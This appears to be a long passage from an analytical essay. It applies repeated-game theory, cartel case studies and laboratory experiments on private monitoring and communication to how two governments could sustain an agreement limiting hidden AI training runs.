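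At 99% agreement, the rule works. A is then 95% sure that B shares its alarm, slightly more than the 94% it now needs, and each state gets about 60% of the value of full cooperation. Mailath and Morris's theorem guarantees that some level of agreement is enough but doesn't give the level. Here it is nearly 99%, which would be hard for two intelligence services to reach.

### Common p-belief

Common knowledge has no degrees, and almost-public signals do not produce it. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with belief of at least some probability *p*. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) defines common *p*-belief between two people as holding when both give a fact a probability of at least *p*, both give a probability of at least *p* to both doing so, and so on without end.

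Monderer and Samet found a way to avoid checking an endless list of beliefs. They call an event *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*. Such an event is common *p*-belief whenever it happens, so it is enough to check one conditional probability. In the example, the event that both agencies have an alarm is common 0.79-belief at 95% agreement and common 0.95-belief at 99%, but only common 0.1-belief when errors are independent. Mailath and Morris point out that their definition of almost-public monitoring amounts to requiring each shared signal to be *p*-evident for a *p* close to 1.

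This makes it possible to measure how close two sides are to common knowledge. In principle, two governments could check whether they can rely on their own intelligence by comparing old files and counting how often an alarm on one side matched an alarm on the other.

More intelligence does not always raise the figure. In an example adapted from Morris, two governments, A and B, don't know how many computer halls are active at a disputed site. Starting from zero, each number is slightly less likely than the one before, but there are so many possible numbers that both governments are almost sure at least one hall is active. While neither knows anything further, it is common *p*-belief, for a high *p*, that the site is active. Then both acquire sensors. A's can distinguish zero from other numbers, but not 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. B's can't distinguish 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and so on.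 If B's sensor shows "0 or 1", B thinks the site is probably idle. If A's shows "1 or 2", A knows the site is active but thinks 1 is the likelier number, in which case B thinks it is probably idle. If B's shows "2 or 3", B thinks 2 is likelier, in which case A's shows "1 or 2". The same reasoning applies to every higher number. Although each government has learned more about the site, it has become less sure of what the other thinks, so however many halls are active, it is never common *p*-belief, for any *p* of one half or more, that the site is active.

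It helps when the two sides' information becomes more alike. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) compares signals that are equally informative about the facts but differ in how similar they are across players. Greater similarity widens the range of cases in which a fact is common *p*-belief, even though no player's own estimate of the fact changes. Accuracy and similarity are therefore separate properties, and intelligence spending mostly improves accuracy.

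### How much cooperation a short memory can support

If only strategies with short memories survive, players may achieve much less. In an example by Cole and Kocherlakota, limiting memory drastically reduced what players could sustain in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma with public signals. Hörner and Olszewski (2009), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?*, traced this result to the example's requirement that players always behave alike. They dropped that requirement and proved a folk theorem for public signals with finite memory, which they extended to private signals that are close to public. Mailath and Morris had earlier published a proof for a narrower case, but it contained an error, which they acknowledged.

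Hörner and Olszewski's 2006 draft, *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, explains the construction. Play alternates between long regular phases, in which players reward and punish each other as usual, and short phases in which they use their actions as a code for how the next regular phase should go. Once they have sent the code, they can forget the events behind it. Noise garbles some of the code, so the players repeat each element until the message is almost certain to get through.

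The draft's conditions are hard for two governments to meet. There must be at least as many possible signals as combinations of actions, so the evidence must help to tell whether A, B, both or neither hid a run, and a yes-or-no alarm is not enough. The players also need a shared lottery. The memory used in the construction grows without limit as the players become more patient, and how closely their signals must agree may depend on patience too. With two players, the theorem covers only outcomes that are better for both than an equilibrium of the single round. This restriction does not weaken the theorem in the prisoner's dilemma, because the single-round equilibrium, in which both hide every run, already gives each player the worst outcome the other can force on it.

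Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, object that the construction needs players to be indifferent between several messages, so its strategies must be tuned to the fine details of the monitoring. Their own strategies make complying strictly better than deviating, but require signals that are almost always right as well as almost public. One version uses announcement rounds at fixed dates. Both players cooperate in such a round only if the previous cycle went well, and their conduct in that round alone determines whether the next cycle will be cooperative. An agreement with scheduled reviews would work similarly if each review alone determined whether the parties cooperated until the next one, though diplomats could announce their judgments in words rather than through their actions.

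### What would bring two states' signals on AI together

None of these theorems is about AI or intelligence agencies, so the rest of this section is inference from them. A's alarm about B is almost public only if B can tell that A probably has one.

B's knowledge of its own conduct helps it infer what A has seen mainly when B has cheated. If B has hidden a large training run, it knows there is something to find and can take a sudden coolness on A's part as a sign that A has found it. The theory most needs this link when the agreement is working and both states comply. Every alarm is then false, and B's knowledge that it is innocent gives it no reason to expect one. B can recognize that A has had a false alarm only if it knows that something innocent looks guilty.

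Construction can supply such knowledge. A data centre big enough to matter takes up land and needs power lines and cooling equipment, which both governments can see. B also knows which of its undeclared buildings resemble training sites. If A responds only to these outward signs, B can often work out which one prompted the response, even when B has done nothing wrong.

B can predict A's signals even better if it knows what A can see. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and a government that knows when they pass and how much detail they record can judge which of its activities are visible. But a government that wants to cheat can use the same knowledge to decide where to put a hidden run. Measures that improve coordination by making A's signals more predictable to B may therefore also make A less likely to catch B cheating.

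### What would drive them apart

A human source or an intercepted message is valuable because the other side doesn't know about it. Suppose the agencies agree 99% of the time on the visible evidence, and A also has an informant inside one of B's laboratories. In one round, the informant reports a hidden run while the visible evidence gives A an all-clear. If B is honest, B has about a 0.6% chance of having an alarm in that round. Under the one-round rule, A then has no reason to retaliate, just as it has no reason to act on a lone alarm when errors are independent. Mailath and Morris show that cooperation can survive signals with no public counterpart, provided they are rare. An agency whose best evidence usually came from such sources would not meet that condition.

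Different analytic standards do less damage if they are known and stable. If A's analysts raise an alarm at 50% confidence and B's wait for 80%, each side can learn to allow for the difference. Evidence close to a cutoff causes more trouble. In *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya and Takahashi (2010) study two players who each estimate the same quantity with a small error and punish for one round if the estimate falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. The two nearly always agree. But when a player's estimate has only just crossed the cutoff, the other's is about equally likely to be on either side. In the example of A and B, retaliation requires more than 90% confidence that the other side shares the alarm, so even odds are too low. A would not retaliate in such cases, and the rule would no longer be an equilibrium. Shifting the cutoff a little doesn't help,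 because some estimates will fall close to the new one.

This result is compatible with Mailath and Morris's finding that short memories are safe, because the two papers define "nearly agree" differently. Mailath and Morris require a player to be nearly certain of the other's signal whatever its own signal is, while Sugaya and Takahashi require agreement only on average. The published version of Sugaya and Takahashi's paper (2013) extends the negative result to a wide class of equilibria that rely on coordinated responses. It generally doesn't apply to belief-free equilibria, because in those a player doesn't care what the other has seen.

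The stricter condition suits evidence that comes in distinct kinds, such as whether a building exists or whether a declaration arrived. But a compute threshold is a cutoff on a continuous quantity that outsiders can only estimate. Two agencies would probably agree about a run at twenty times the threshold but could easily disagree about one slightly above it. Developers who want to train the largest permitted model would have reason to keep their runs close to the threshold.

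Signals that would otherwise match can also differ because the two sides receive them at different times. Sugaya and Takahashi describe work by Fudenberg and Olszewski in which players see the same signals at different times, and each knows only its own timing. In that work, one long-lived player faces a succession of short-lived partners, and the private timing can lower the best payoff from cutoff rules. If A's analysts get to an image in March and B works out only in July how the site must have looked, the two governments will be like players whose signals disagree for some months.

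A government can sometimes turn secret evidence into shared evidence. If an informant names a site, A can point its satellites there and respond to what they show, which B knows A can see. But a hidden run inside an existing, declared data centre may leave nothing to photograph, and A would then have to tell B what it knows. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2023) identifies conditions under which a folk theorem with strict incentives holds for players who can exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna have shown how such messages can help when private signals are correlated, since reports about related evidence can be compared.

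## Theory: what exchanging reports can restore

A can tell B about its evidence even if the evidence itself is secret. If both governments announced after every round what their agencies had found, each would know what the other had heard, and the announcements could replace a joint inspectorate's report. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, point out that such talk adds nothing under perfect or public monitoring if the players have a shared lottery. It can help under private monitoring, but only if the players have a reason to tell the truth.

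### Why A would keep quiet

Suppose A and B agree to announce their signals and to permanently stop declaring as soon as either announces a bad one. As before, *g* = *l* = 5/14, δ = 0.9, and each signal has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Both states comply in the first round, but A's agency wrongly reports that B hid a run.

As before, A can tell that the alarm is false, but now it has to decide whether to report the alarm rather than whether to retaliate. If A announces the alarm, cooperation ends and A gets nothing from then on. If A announces a good signal instead, cooperation probably continues. A therefore lies, and because B can predict this, B can hide runs without risk. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) explains that a player doesn't want to trigger a sanction that will hurt it too.

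Compte found a way round this, as did Kandori and Matsushima (1998) in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, published in the same issue of *Econometrica*. They set rewards and penalties so that a player's announcement doesn't affect its own future payoff. The player then gains nothing by lying, and the theorists assume it tells the truth.

Exchanging reports restores cooperation most easily when there are at least three players. Suppose a third state, C, joins the agreement and watches the other two. If C announces that A hid a run, A has to compensate B in later rounds. C neither gives nor receives compensation, so it gains nothing by lying. False alarms also waste little, because B gains what A loses. But C has to be able to tell a violation by A from a violation by B, or nobody will know who should compensate whom. *Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara, 2005) gives the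 number of different signals that Kandori and Matsushima's condition typically requires. For two suspects who each choose between declaring and hiding, the number is three. A bare alarm allows only two signals, alarm or no alarm, so C's agency would have to say which state it suspected.

With only A and B, the accuser always has a stake in the penalty. The method can still work if B's penalty leaves A exactly as well off as before. In the example, A could hide a run in every penalty round while a shared lottery selected 74% of those rounds for B to declare in. A would average 1 a round, as it does under full cooperation, and B would average −0.26. A would profit from inventing violations if B declared more often than that, and would lose by reporting real ones if B declared less often.

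Compte shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome, but proves a folk theorem only for three or more players. In *Collusion through mediated communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring*, Aoyagi (2005) notes that the two-player results in both 1998 papers restrict the payoffs and require independent errors.

### Holding reports back

Penalties reduce the gains from cooperation because false alarms also trigger them. If A and B announce their signals every round and use a penalty just heavy enough to deter a hidden run, each loses about 4.5% of the value of full cooperation. They lose the same amount under the belief-free strategy of random retaliation.

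Compte reduces this loss by delaying the announcements. Suppose the governments report only after every second round, and B is penalized only if both of A's signals were bad. If B is honest, the chance of a penalty falls from 10% to 1%. A single hidden run raises it to 9%, an increase of only 8 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about eleven times as heavy. The expected penalty for an honest B now arises once every two rounds instead of every round, and the loss falls to about 2.3%.

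Longer delays would reduce the loss further, but they need heavier penalties. For a two-round delay, the penalty has to lower B's payoff by about 5.5, when full cooperation is worth 10. For a three-round delay, it would have to lower it by about 61, which is more than B has to lose. If each round lasts half a year, A and B could therefore hold their reports back for a year. More patient states could wait longer.

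The delay also works only if B can't tell how its review is going. If B learned after the first round that A had a good signal, it could hide a run in the second without risk. B can't learn this if the two agencies' errors are independent. Obara warns that even a slight correlation can be a serious obstacle when reports cover many rounds, because a player may realise midway that a penalty has become unlikely. Evidence that both agencies share helps governments retaliate together, but it makes delayed reports less useful.

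Obara's solution uses everyone's announcements to set the chance of a bad mark. An honest player faces the same chance whatever it has privately seen, so it learns nothing useful before the reports come out. Cheating or misreporting raises the chance, because a false announcement tends to fit poorly with the others. The solution can work with only two players, but their signals must be suitably related. In Obara's example, both players get noisy readings of the same hidden quantity, and a player who cooperates gets a more accurate reading than one who cheats.

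### Comparing reports

Awaya and Krishna use disagreement between players' signals as evidence of cheating. In their example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player sees one of two signals, which are equally likely whatever anyone does, so a player learns nothing about the other's conduct from its own signal alone. But the players' signals differ with only a small probability, 2ε, if both cooperate, and half the time if either cheats.

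Without talk, the players can't cooperate at all, however patient they are. With talk, they announce their signals after each round and cooperate until two announcements differ. A player who cheats causes a mismatch with probability one half, whatever it announces. A player who cooperates and then announces the wrong signal causes one almost every time. This strategy is an equilibrium for any δ above 1/2 if ε is small enough, and each player's average payoff is

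2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + 2δε).

With δ = 0.9 and mismatches in 2% of honest rounds, the players get about 85% of the value of full cooperation. A single lie after cooperating reduces a player's expected future payoffs by about 14.6, while cheating once gains the player 1. Players therefore have a strong reason to tell the truth, which they lack in the 1998 schemes. In an earlier paper, from 2016, Awaya and Krishna found a similar pattern in a market with two sellers, whose sales are more closely correlated when both keep to the agreed price.

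The method fails if a cheat can work out what an honest player would have said. Awaya and Krishna show this by reversing how the signals are correlated, so that they nearly always match when both players cheat and are unrelated otherwise. A cheat can then announce a signal at random and nobody can distinguish its announcements from honest ones, so cooperation is impossible even when the players can talk.

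A state that hides a training run is in a similar position to this second cheat. If B hides a run, it knows more about that run than A does and can usually guess what it would have reported if it had been honest. Comparing reports would work better for shared tasks, such as A and B jointly monitoring data centres in other countries, because a state that neglected its part would not know what to report.

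Very patient players can cooperate without talking in almost all games, so talking matters most when patience is limited. Awaya and Krishna derive an upper limit on what players of a given patience can achieve without talking. For the payoffs and discount factor of A and B, that limit rules out full cooperation only if each agency is right less than about 51% of the time, so the result doesn't show that governments with more accurate intelligence need to talk.

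### Lies that nobody can prove

Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves that sufficiently patient players who can communicate can sustain almost any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single-round game. For each player, someone else's signals need only distinguish statistically between that player's actions, and a yes-or-no alarm can be enough.

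The players judge each other on long records, as in Matsushima's review phases. In Sugaya's illustration, a cooperating partner produces a good signal on 60% of days and a cheating partner on 30%, so a year's total is almost conclusive. But if errors are correlated, a partner may learn that it already has more good signals than it needs and start cheating. When this happens, the players use talk to coordinate their response.

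Even when players can talk, they have no precise evidence that one of them has lied. When two players make announcements that rarely occur together, nobody can tell which player is more suspicious. Sugaya's solution is to punish both with a long period without cooperation. If A and B did this, one government's lie could suspend the agreement for both.

In Kandori and Matsushima's approach, players are honest only because lying gains them nothing. McLean and colleagues address this weakness by requiring every deviation, including any lie that affects later play, to reduce the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount. As a share of the total payoff, this amount shrinks to zero as players become more patient, and McLean and colleagues show that no equilibrium can avoid this.

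One of their conditions also prevents the theorem in this form from covering A and B. At certain points, the messages of everyone except A must reveal whether B has cheated, but with only two states, those messages are B's own, and B can write what it likes. McLean and colleagues also describe a version with weaker conditions, in which the required loss itself shrinks to zero.

Players' indifference between lying and reporting truthfully may be less of a problem than it seems. The equilibria of Compte, Kandori and Matsushima, and Obara pass Heller's stability test because players strictly prefer to cooperate and gain nothing by starting to lie. But this holds only if players have no reason outside the game to lie, and governments often have one.

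### Cartels that exchanged sales figures

Price-fixing cartels have used similar methods. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe several such cartels, drawing mostly on European Commission decisions. The members sold to industrial customers at privately negotiated prices, so no firm could see its rivals' prices or sales.

The five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, ran a cartel from the early 1990s to mid-1995. Each firm had a sales quota and reported its sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, one of the five, who prepared monthly scorecards. A firm that exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had fallen short of their quotas. Some firms cheated on their reports. Cheil said it had given the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5% of its global quota for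 1992. An internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Despite the cheating, Harrington and Skrzypacz judge the cartel largely successful.

The citric acid cartel, which ran from 1991 to 1995, had a similar system. The firms reported monthly to an executive of Hoffmann-La Roche, a member of the cartel, and Swiss auditors checked the figures. In November 1991 the members decided that one firm, Haarmann and Reimer, had to buy 7,000 tons from a competitor. Production stayed very close to the plan. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 had already used the same idea, charging countries $4 for each ton above their quota and paying them $2 for each ton below it.

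Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model to explain why firms would report honestly. Each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every unit it reports, which removes the gain from undercutting the agreed price but tempts the firm to report too little. The scheme offsets this temptation by making the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. Even honest cartels will then sometimes collapse, so the scheme works only if demand is fairly steady. If demand is equally likely to take any value within a range, the top of the range must be less than three times the bottom for three firms, and less than twice the bottom for four.

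The firms in this model know roughly how large the total should be. For AI, estimates of the number of advanced chips in each country could provide a similar check, although an undeclared chip may be doing ordinary work. A more basic problem is that a firm can prove a sale with an invoice but can't prove that it made no others. Likewise, a state could document its declared runs but couldn't show that it had no hidden ones.

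These cases show that rivals with strong reasons to cheat sometimes kept agreements going for years using mostly unverified figures. They are weaker evidence that exchanging the figures is what kept the agreements going. The files come from cartels that the authorities caught, which may not be typical. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, note that several recent cartels instead worked to keep members' actions and results private from one another. One reason is that a firm can cheat more profitably when it knows more about its rivals.

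### What governments would have to reveal

A firm that reports its own sales gives away commercial information, but a government that reports an alarm about another may expose its sources and methods, meaning the people, systems and techniques behind its intelligence. The theorems require only a bare message, so A could announce an alarm without showing a photograph or naming an informant. But if only thirty people at B's laboratory knew about the run, B would know from the announcement alone where to look for the leak. B could also stage suspicious activity at different sites and learn from A's reports which sites A can see.

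Delayed reports would reduce this risk, because a year-old alarm reveals less about where a source is now. But they would also give B more time to benefit from a hidden run.

In the models, governments lose nothing by sending messages. If reporting an alarm carries even a small risk to a source, a government that is otherwise indifferent between telling the truth and lying will keep quiet. Outside motives can also favour false accusations. A may want an excuse to expand its own programme, or hope that an accusation will turn other countries against B. A third state would solve the problem only if it had good intelligence on both and didn't care which of them was penalised, and an ally of either probably would care.

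Compensation is harder to arrange between states than in a cartel. Chemical firms often bought from one another anyway, so their compensating purchases attracted little attention, and they could measure gains and losses in money. States could instead trade computing allowances, lowering B's compute threshold and raising A's after a violation by B. But A would then gain from accusing B falsely. And if B believed that a lead in AI would be decisive, it might refuse any penalty that would make it lose that lead.

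### Reporting to a neutral body

The governments could instead report in confidence to a neutral body, which would then tell each of them what to do. B would not have to learn what A had reported or how A knew. *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* (Tomala, 2009) proves a folk theorem for private monitoring with such a mediator, and McLean and colleagues note that this theorem's conditions are weaker than those of their own.

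Confidentiality alone doesn't make the reports honest. If the body tells both states to stop declaring after any bad report, A again has reason to conceal a false alarm. In Aoyagi's solution, the mediator sometimes secretly tells a player to defect. In the AI example, the body would occasionally tell B to hide a run and then see whether A reported it. The agreement would end if A reported a hidden run when the body had told B to declare, or failed to report one when the body had told B to hide. A has a reason to pass on a bad signal because it could now be correctly detecting a run that B was told to hide.

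With a 10% error rate, the body would have to order a hidden run in at least 10% of rounds. At exactly 10%, a bad signal is as likely to come from an ordered run as from a mistake. In practice, the body could arrange exercises in which B carried out a harmless undeclared run without A being told. These would test both A's intelligence gathering and its willingness to report what it found.

Aoyagi's folk theorem requires almost perfect monitoring. If each agency erred 10% of the time, at least one would contradict the body's instructions in 19% of rounds, so ending the agreement at the first mismatch would be far too harsh.

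Aoyagi also assumes that the mediator has no interests of its own. The lysine cartel's figures went to an executive of Ajinomoto, which was itself hiding sales. An international body could have staff loyal to one government, and both intelligence services would have good reason to recruit them. A might therefore withhold its best evidence even from the body. Such a body would have some precedents, since arms-control treaties have set up consultative commissions and governments have given intelligence to inspectorates.

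A body that only collects reports would still depend on two interested parties. If A accused B and B denied it, the body would have no direct evidence of which was lying. With its own inspectors or sensors, it could act as the third player in the 1998 theorems, observing both states and gaining nothing from a finding against either.

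## Laboratory experiments on public and private monitoring

The theorems describe what perfectly rational players could achieve. Economists have paid real people to play these games, and the players cooperated under private monitoring without long reviews, mediators or carefully tuned lotteries. The implications for governments depend on how the players did this.

In a typical experiment, a computer pairs anonymous subjects for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round the game continues with a fixed probability, which takes the place of the discount factor. When the game ends, the subjects get new partners and start a new one. Researchers look mainly at the last few games of a session, when subjects have had time to learn.

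### Cooperation without talk

The payoffs of A and B, their 10% error rate and their discount factor of 0.9 come from an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, who recruited 206 subjects at New York University. Each subject played under only one kind of monitoring: perfect, public or private.

The table gives cooperation rates in the last four games and estimates of how many subjects used lenient or forgiving strategies. Lenient strategies don't punish a single bad signal, and forgiving ones return to cooperation after punishing.

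| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the first round** | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **Lenient strategies** | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| **Forgiving strategies** | 46% | 53% | 45% |

These figures come from the 2015 working paper. In the abstract of the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) again report cooperation in all three treatments and more leniency under noise. They don't mention forgiveness there, and the difference in forgiveness between public and private monitoring could easily have been due to chance.

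Subjects with private signals cooperated as much as subjects who saw everything (perfect monitoring). They cooperated 12 percentage points less than subjects with public signals, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment had only four sessions per treatment, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The difference between public and perfect monitoring was significant, but earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether a little noise raises or lowers cooperation.

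Habitual kindness does not fully explain the cooperation. First-round cooperation under private monitoring was 26 percentage points higher than Aoyagi and colleagues would have expected in a single-round game with the same payoffs, so the prospect of future rounds did affect behaviour. Partners also made the same choice 66% of the time, compared with 71% with public signals. After the first round, their choices matched about 12 percentage points more often than they would have if each had chosen independently.

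Because *g* and *l* are equal in this game, the cooperation rate equals the average payoff as a share of the payoff from full cooperation. Subjects with private signals therefore earned 46% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Sekiguchi's strategy would have given them about 68% and the belief-free strategy about 95%. Subjects with perfect monitoring also earned 46%, though they could have earned 100% with a grim trigger. The main obstacle in this laboratory was that roughly one-third of subjects started by defecting, both with private signals and with perfect monitoring.

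### What subjects did after a bad signal

In theory, A should ignore a single bad private signal if it knows that B complied. Laboratory subjects did not know whether their partners had complied. Under private monitoring, 39% of subjects defected in the first round, so a bad signal after that round correctly indicated defection about 85% of the time. Sekiguchi's players have to randomise to create this kind of doubt, but in the laboratory it came from the estimated 27% of subjects who always defected.

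Subjects took a bad signal seriously but did not treat it as proof. Under private monitoring, subjects who had just cooperated did so again 92% of the time after a good signal and 47% after a bad one. The most common cooperative strategy, used by an estimated 20% of subjects, was to keep a running tally of good and bad signals and cooperate unless the tally was negative. This strategy is a small-scale version of the review phases in Matsushima's theorem. About another 10% tolerated two bad signals in a row but defected permanently after a third.

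In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019) attribute leniency to randomness in subjects' responses rather than to waiting for more evidence. They estimate that 60–80% of their subjects played generous tit-for-tat, in which a player responds to the latest signal with some randomness, so a bad signal makes defection more likely but not certain.

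The disagreement is partly about method. Both teams started with a list of possible strategies and estimated which mixture best fit the choices they observed. Aoyagi and colleagues listed only strategies without deliberate randomness, while Kayaba and colleagues included many that randomize.

How a partner responds to bad signals affects deterrence. A state with a clean record can hide a training run with little risk of immediate punishment if its partner waits for three bad signals before retaliating. A partner that retaliates at random might respond to the first one.

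### Weak evidence and weak retaliation

The belief-free strategy requires the probability of cooperating to be about 0.37 higher after a good signal than after a bad one, or 0.29 higher without noise. The average subject's gap was 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.30 under private monitoring and 0.25 under public monitoring, so people reacted most strongly when they knew for certain what the other player had done.

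Under the formula for that strategy, a gap of 0.30 with private signals reduces a defector's expected future payoffs by about 0.29, less than the 0.36 gained by defecting. Under perfect monitoring, the expected loss is about 0.43, which is enough to deter defection. The formula understates deterrence under noise because many subjects also reacted to older signals. Aoyagi and colleagues suspect that these longer memories are one reason the results don't match theory.

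Kayaba and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by varying the accuracy of private signals, which were right 90% of the time in some games and 70% in others. For the payoffs of A and B, this drop in accuracy would require the gap to rise from 0.37 to 0.73. The subjects did not retaliate more when signals were less accurate, and may have retaliated slightly less. Their retaliation was at least about as strong as equilibrium required with the accurate signals, but much too weak with the inaccurate ones, so defecting tended to pay better than cooperating when signals were inaccurate.

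The subjects' behaviour conflicts with the belief-free theory, but it is easy to understand. Most people think weak evidence justifies a mild response, while the equilibrium requires a harsher one. Officials who think as most people do would retaliate least over the AI activities they can see least well, which are also the safest ones to cheat on.

Theory may also explain why people don't play belief-free equilibria. Barton (2026) proves that belief-free equilibria with any cooperation cannot exist if players' preferences are even slightly private in a realistic way and their private signals are independent. These equilibria require players to be exactly indifferent between actions, and small private reasons to prefer one action break that indifference. Such equilibria can still exist if players' information is slightly correlated. Barton argues that theorists should return to equilibria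 that depend on what players believe about each other, and the evidence on bad signals also suggests this.

### Talking before the game and during it

Governments can talk to each other, and *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested how much communication helps people cooperate. At the University of Konstanz, 458 subjects played repeated games under perfect, public or private monitoring. Some could not communicate, some could chat for two minutes before each game, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. Those who chatted could write anything that did not identify them.

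Signals were again wrong 10% of the time, but the conditions were less favorable to cooperation than in New York. *g* was 1 and *l* was 2, in the notation used for A and B, and the game had only an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The following rates are for the last three of seven games and come from the working paper of the same title (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2018).

| | No chat | Chat before the game | Chat before every round |
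|---|---|---|---|
| **First-round cooperation, perfect monitoring** | 38% | 98% | 100% |
| **First-round cooperation, public monitoring** | 28% | 92% | 97% |
| **First-round cooperation, private monitoring** | 43% | 96% | 98% |
| **Private monitoring: cooperated again after cooperating and getting a bad signal** | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| **Private monitoring: cooperated after defecting and getting a bad signal** | 4% | 7% | 37% |

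Without chat, the kind of monitoring again made no clear difference to cooperation. One conversation before the game led nearly everyone to start by cooperating and raised overall cooperation in these games by 66 points under perfect monitoring, 44 under public monitoring and 54 under private monitoring.

When monitoring was noisy, however, cooperation fell sharply unless subjects could keep chatting. Averaged across all seven games, it fell over 11 rounds by 35 points under private monitoring and 31 under public monitoring when subjects could chat only before the game. When they could chat before every round, it fell by less than 1 point under private monitoring and 8 under public monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, it fell by 10 points even when subjects could chat only before the game.

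Noise explains the difference because it keeps creating incidents that the players could not have settled in their first conversation. Even if both players always cooperate, they have only a 35% chance of getting through five rounds without a false bad signal. Suppose one player gets such a signal under private monitoring and defects in response. The partner then probably gets a bad signal too, a correct one, and sees no reason for the defection. If the two can't talk, they rarely recover, as the last row of the table shows. If they can talk, the first player can mention the bad signal before acting on it, and the partner can deny having defected.

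The evidence for this decline is weaker once subjects have gained experience. In the last three games, cooperation under private monitoring fell by 36 points when subjects could chat only beforehand and by 12 points when they could chat repeatedly, but the difference between these declines was no longer significant at the 5% level. Average cooperation was still significantly higher with repeated chat.

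Repeated chat raised cooperation most under public monitoring, where average cooperation was 17 points higher than with chat only beforehand. This does not fit the theory well. Players who already see the same signals have no intelligence to share, and talk should add little once they have a shared lottery. The random number that ended each game could have served as one. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than pooling secret signals, such as reassurance or a fresh promise to cooperate.

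Some of the benefit of repeated talks may not require either side to disclose what its agencies have seen, which would help governments that want to keep their intelligence secret. A could ask for reassurance about a site, or propose to carry on as before, without saying whether it had received an alarm. The experiment did not separate this kind of talk from the exchange of signals, so it does not show how much of the benefit would remain without that exchange.

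### Truth, silence and denial

The theorists who studied communication had to design penalties so that a player would lose nothing by reporting a bad signal. The subjects in Konstanz mostly told the truth without penalties designed this way. In the online appendix to the published article, Dvorak and Fehrler compare what subjects wrote with the signals they had seen. Under private monitoring with repeated chat, 95% of the reports about signals were true. Reports of good signals were true 98% of the time, and reports of bad signals 86% of the time.

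Subjects reported only about a third of the bad signals they received. When they wanted to withhold one, they usually said nothing. They were more open early on, reporting 64% of first bad signals after a clean record, and only 1% then claimed to have seen a good one. These rates may be too low, because the researchers counted a report only when two assistants reading the chats independently agreed on it.

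Many subjects reported a bad signal by telling their partner that they had earned zero points. A player earned zero only by cooperating and getting a bad signal, so these subjects were also claiming to have cooperated. Their partners could not check this claim.

Denials were less reliable than reports. Among subjects whose partner had received a bad signal, 30% of those who had cooperated said they had, while 8% of those who had defected falsely claimed to have cooperated and 3% confessed. A claim to have cooperated after a bad signal was therefore true 61% of the time. Only a little over a quarter of the bad signals were false, so a denial roughly doubled the chance that the subject had cooperated.

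Dvorak and Fehrler estimate that after one player received a bad signal, the chance that both players cooperated was about 66% if that player reported it and about 32% if neither player said anything relevant. This does not prove that reporting caused the cooperation, because subjects who already meant to keep cooperating may also have been more willing to talk.

In this experiment, reporting a bad signal seldom led to punishment. Threats of punishment appeared in less than 1% of the chat entries in the repeated-chat treatments. Few subjects proposed that one player cooperate while the other defected, which is how the truthful equilibrium for this game compensates the injured player. Subjects could report honestly at little risk because the usual response to a complaint was more talk. Governments that tied penalties to reports would face the incentive to stay silent that theorists describe.

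### When the signals prove that someone cheated

Awaya and Krishna showed that players can detect cheating by comparing signals that normally match. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested whether people use such evidence. The signals in this experiment were public, so it represents a case in which both sides have already exchanged truthful reports.

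The analysis covers 136 subjects in Konstanz, who could chat before each game but not during it. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals were always identical if both players had made the same choice, and independent if they had not. A mismatch in that treatment therefore meant that exactly one player had defected, so a player who had cooperated would know that the other had defected. When only one player defected, the signals differed 68% of the time.

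With correlated signals, players could cooperate fully in equilibrium by defecting permanently after the first mismatch. With independent signals, no equilibrium based on the public signals supported any cooperation. The researchers therefore expected more cooperation with correlated signals, but the cooperation rates were 78% with correlation and 79% without it.

The subjects had noticed the correlation. When signals were correlated, more than half used strategies that responded to mismatches, and an estimated 40% defected permanently after the first one. When signals were independent, 76% behaved as if their strategy was to cooperate whatever signals they saw. The difference was clearest when a subject had cooperated and got a bad signal about the partner while the signal about the subject was good. In the next round, 33% of these subjects cooperated if signals were correlated, compared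 with 79% if they were independent.

Better evidence made cheating riskier, but it also removed the doubt that let subjects overlook cheating, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Some subjects defected under both conditions, and when the signals exposed them, their partners punished them and did not forgive. In the last three games, cooperation fell by 19 points over the first five rounds with correlated signals and by 9 points with independent ones.

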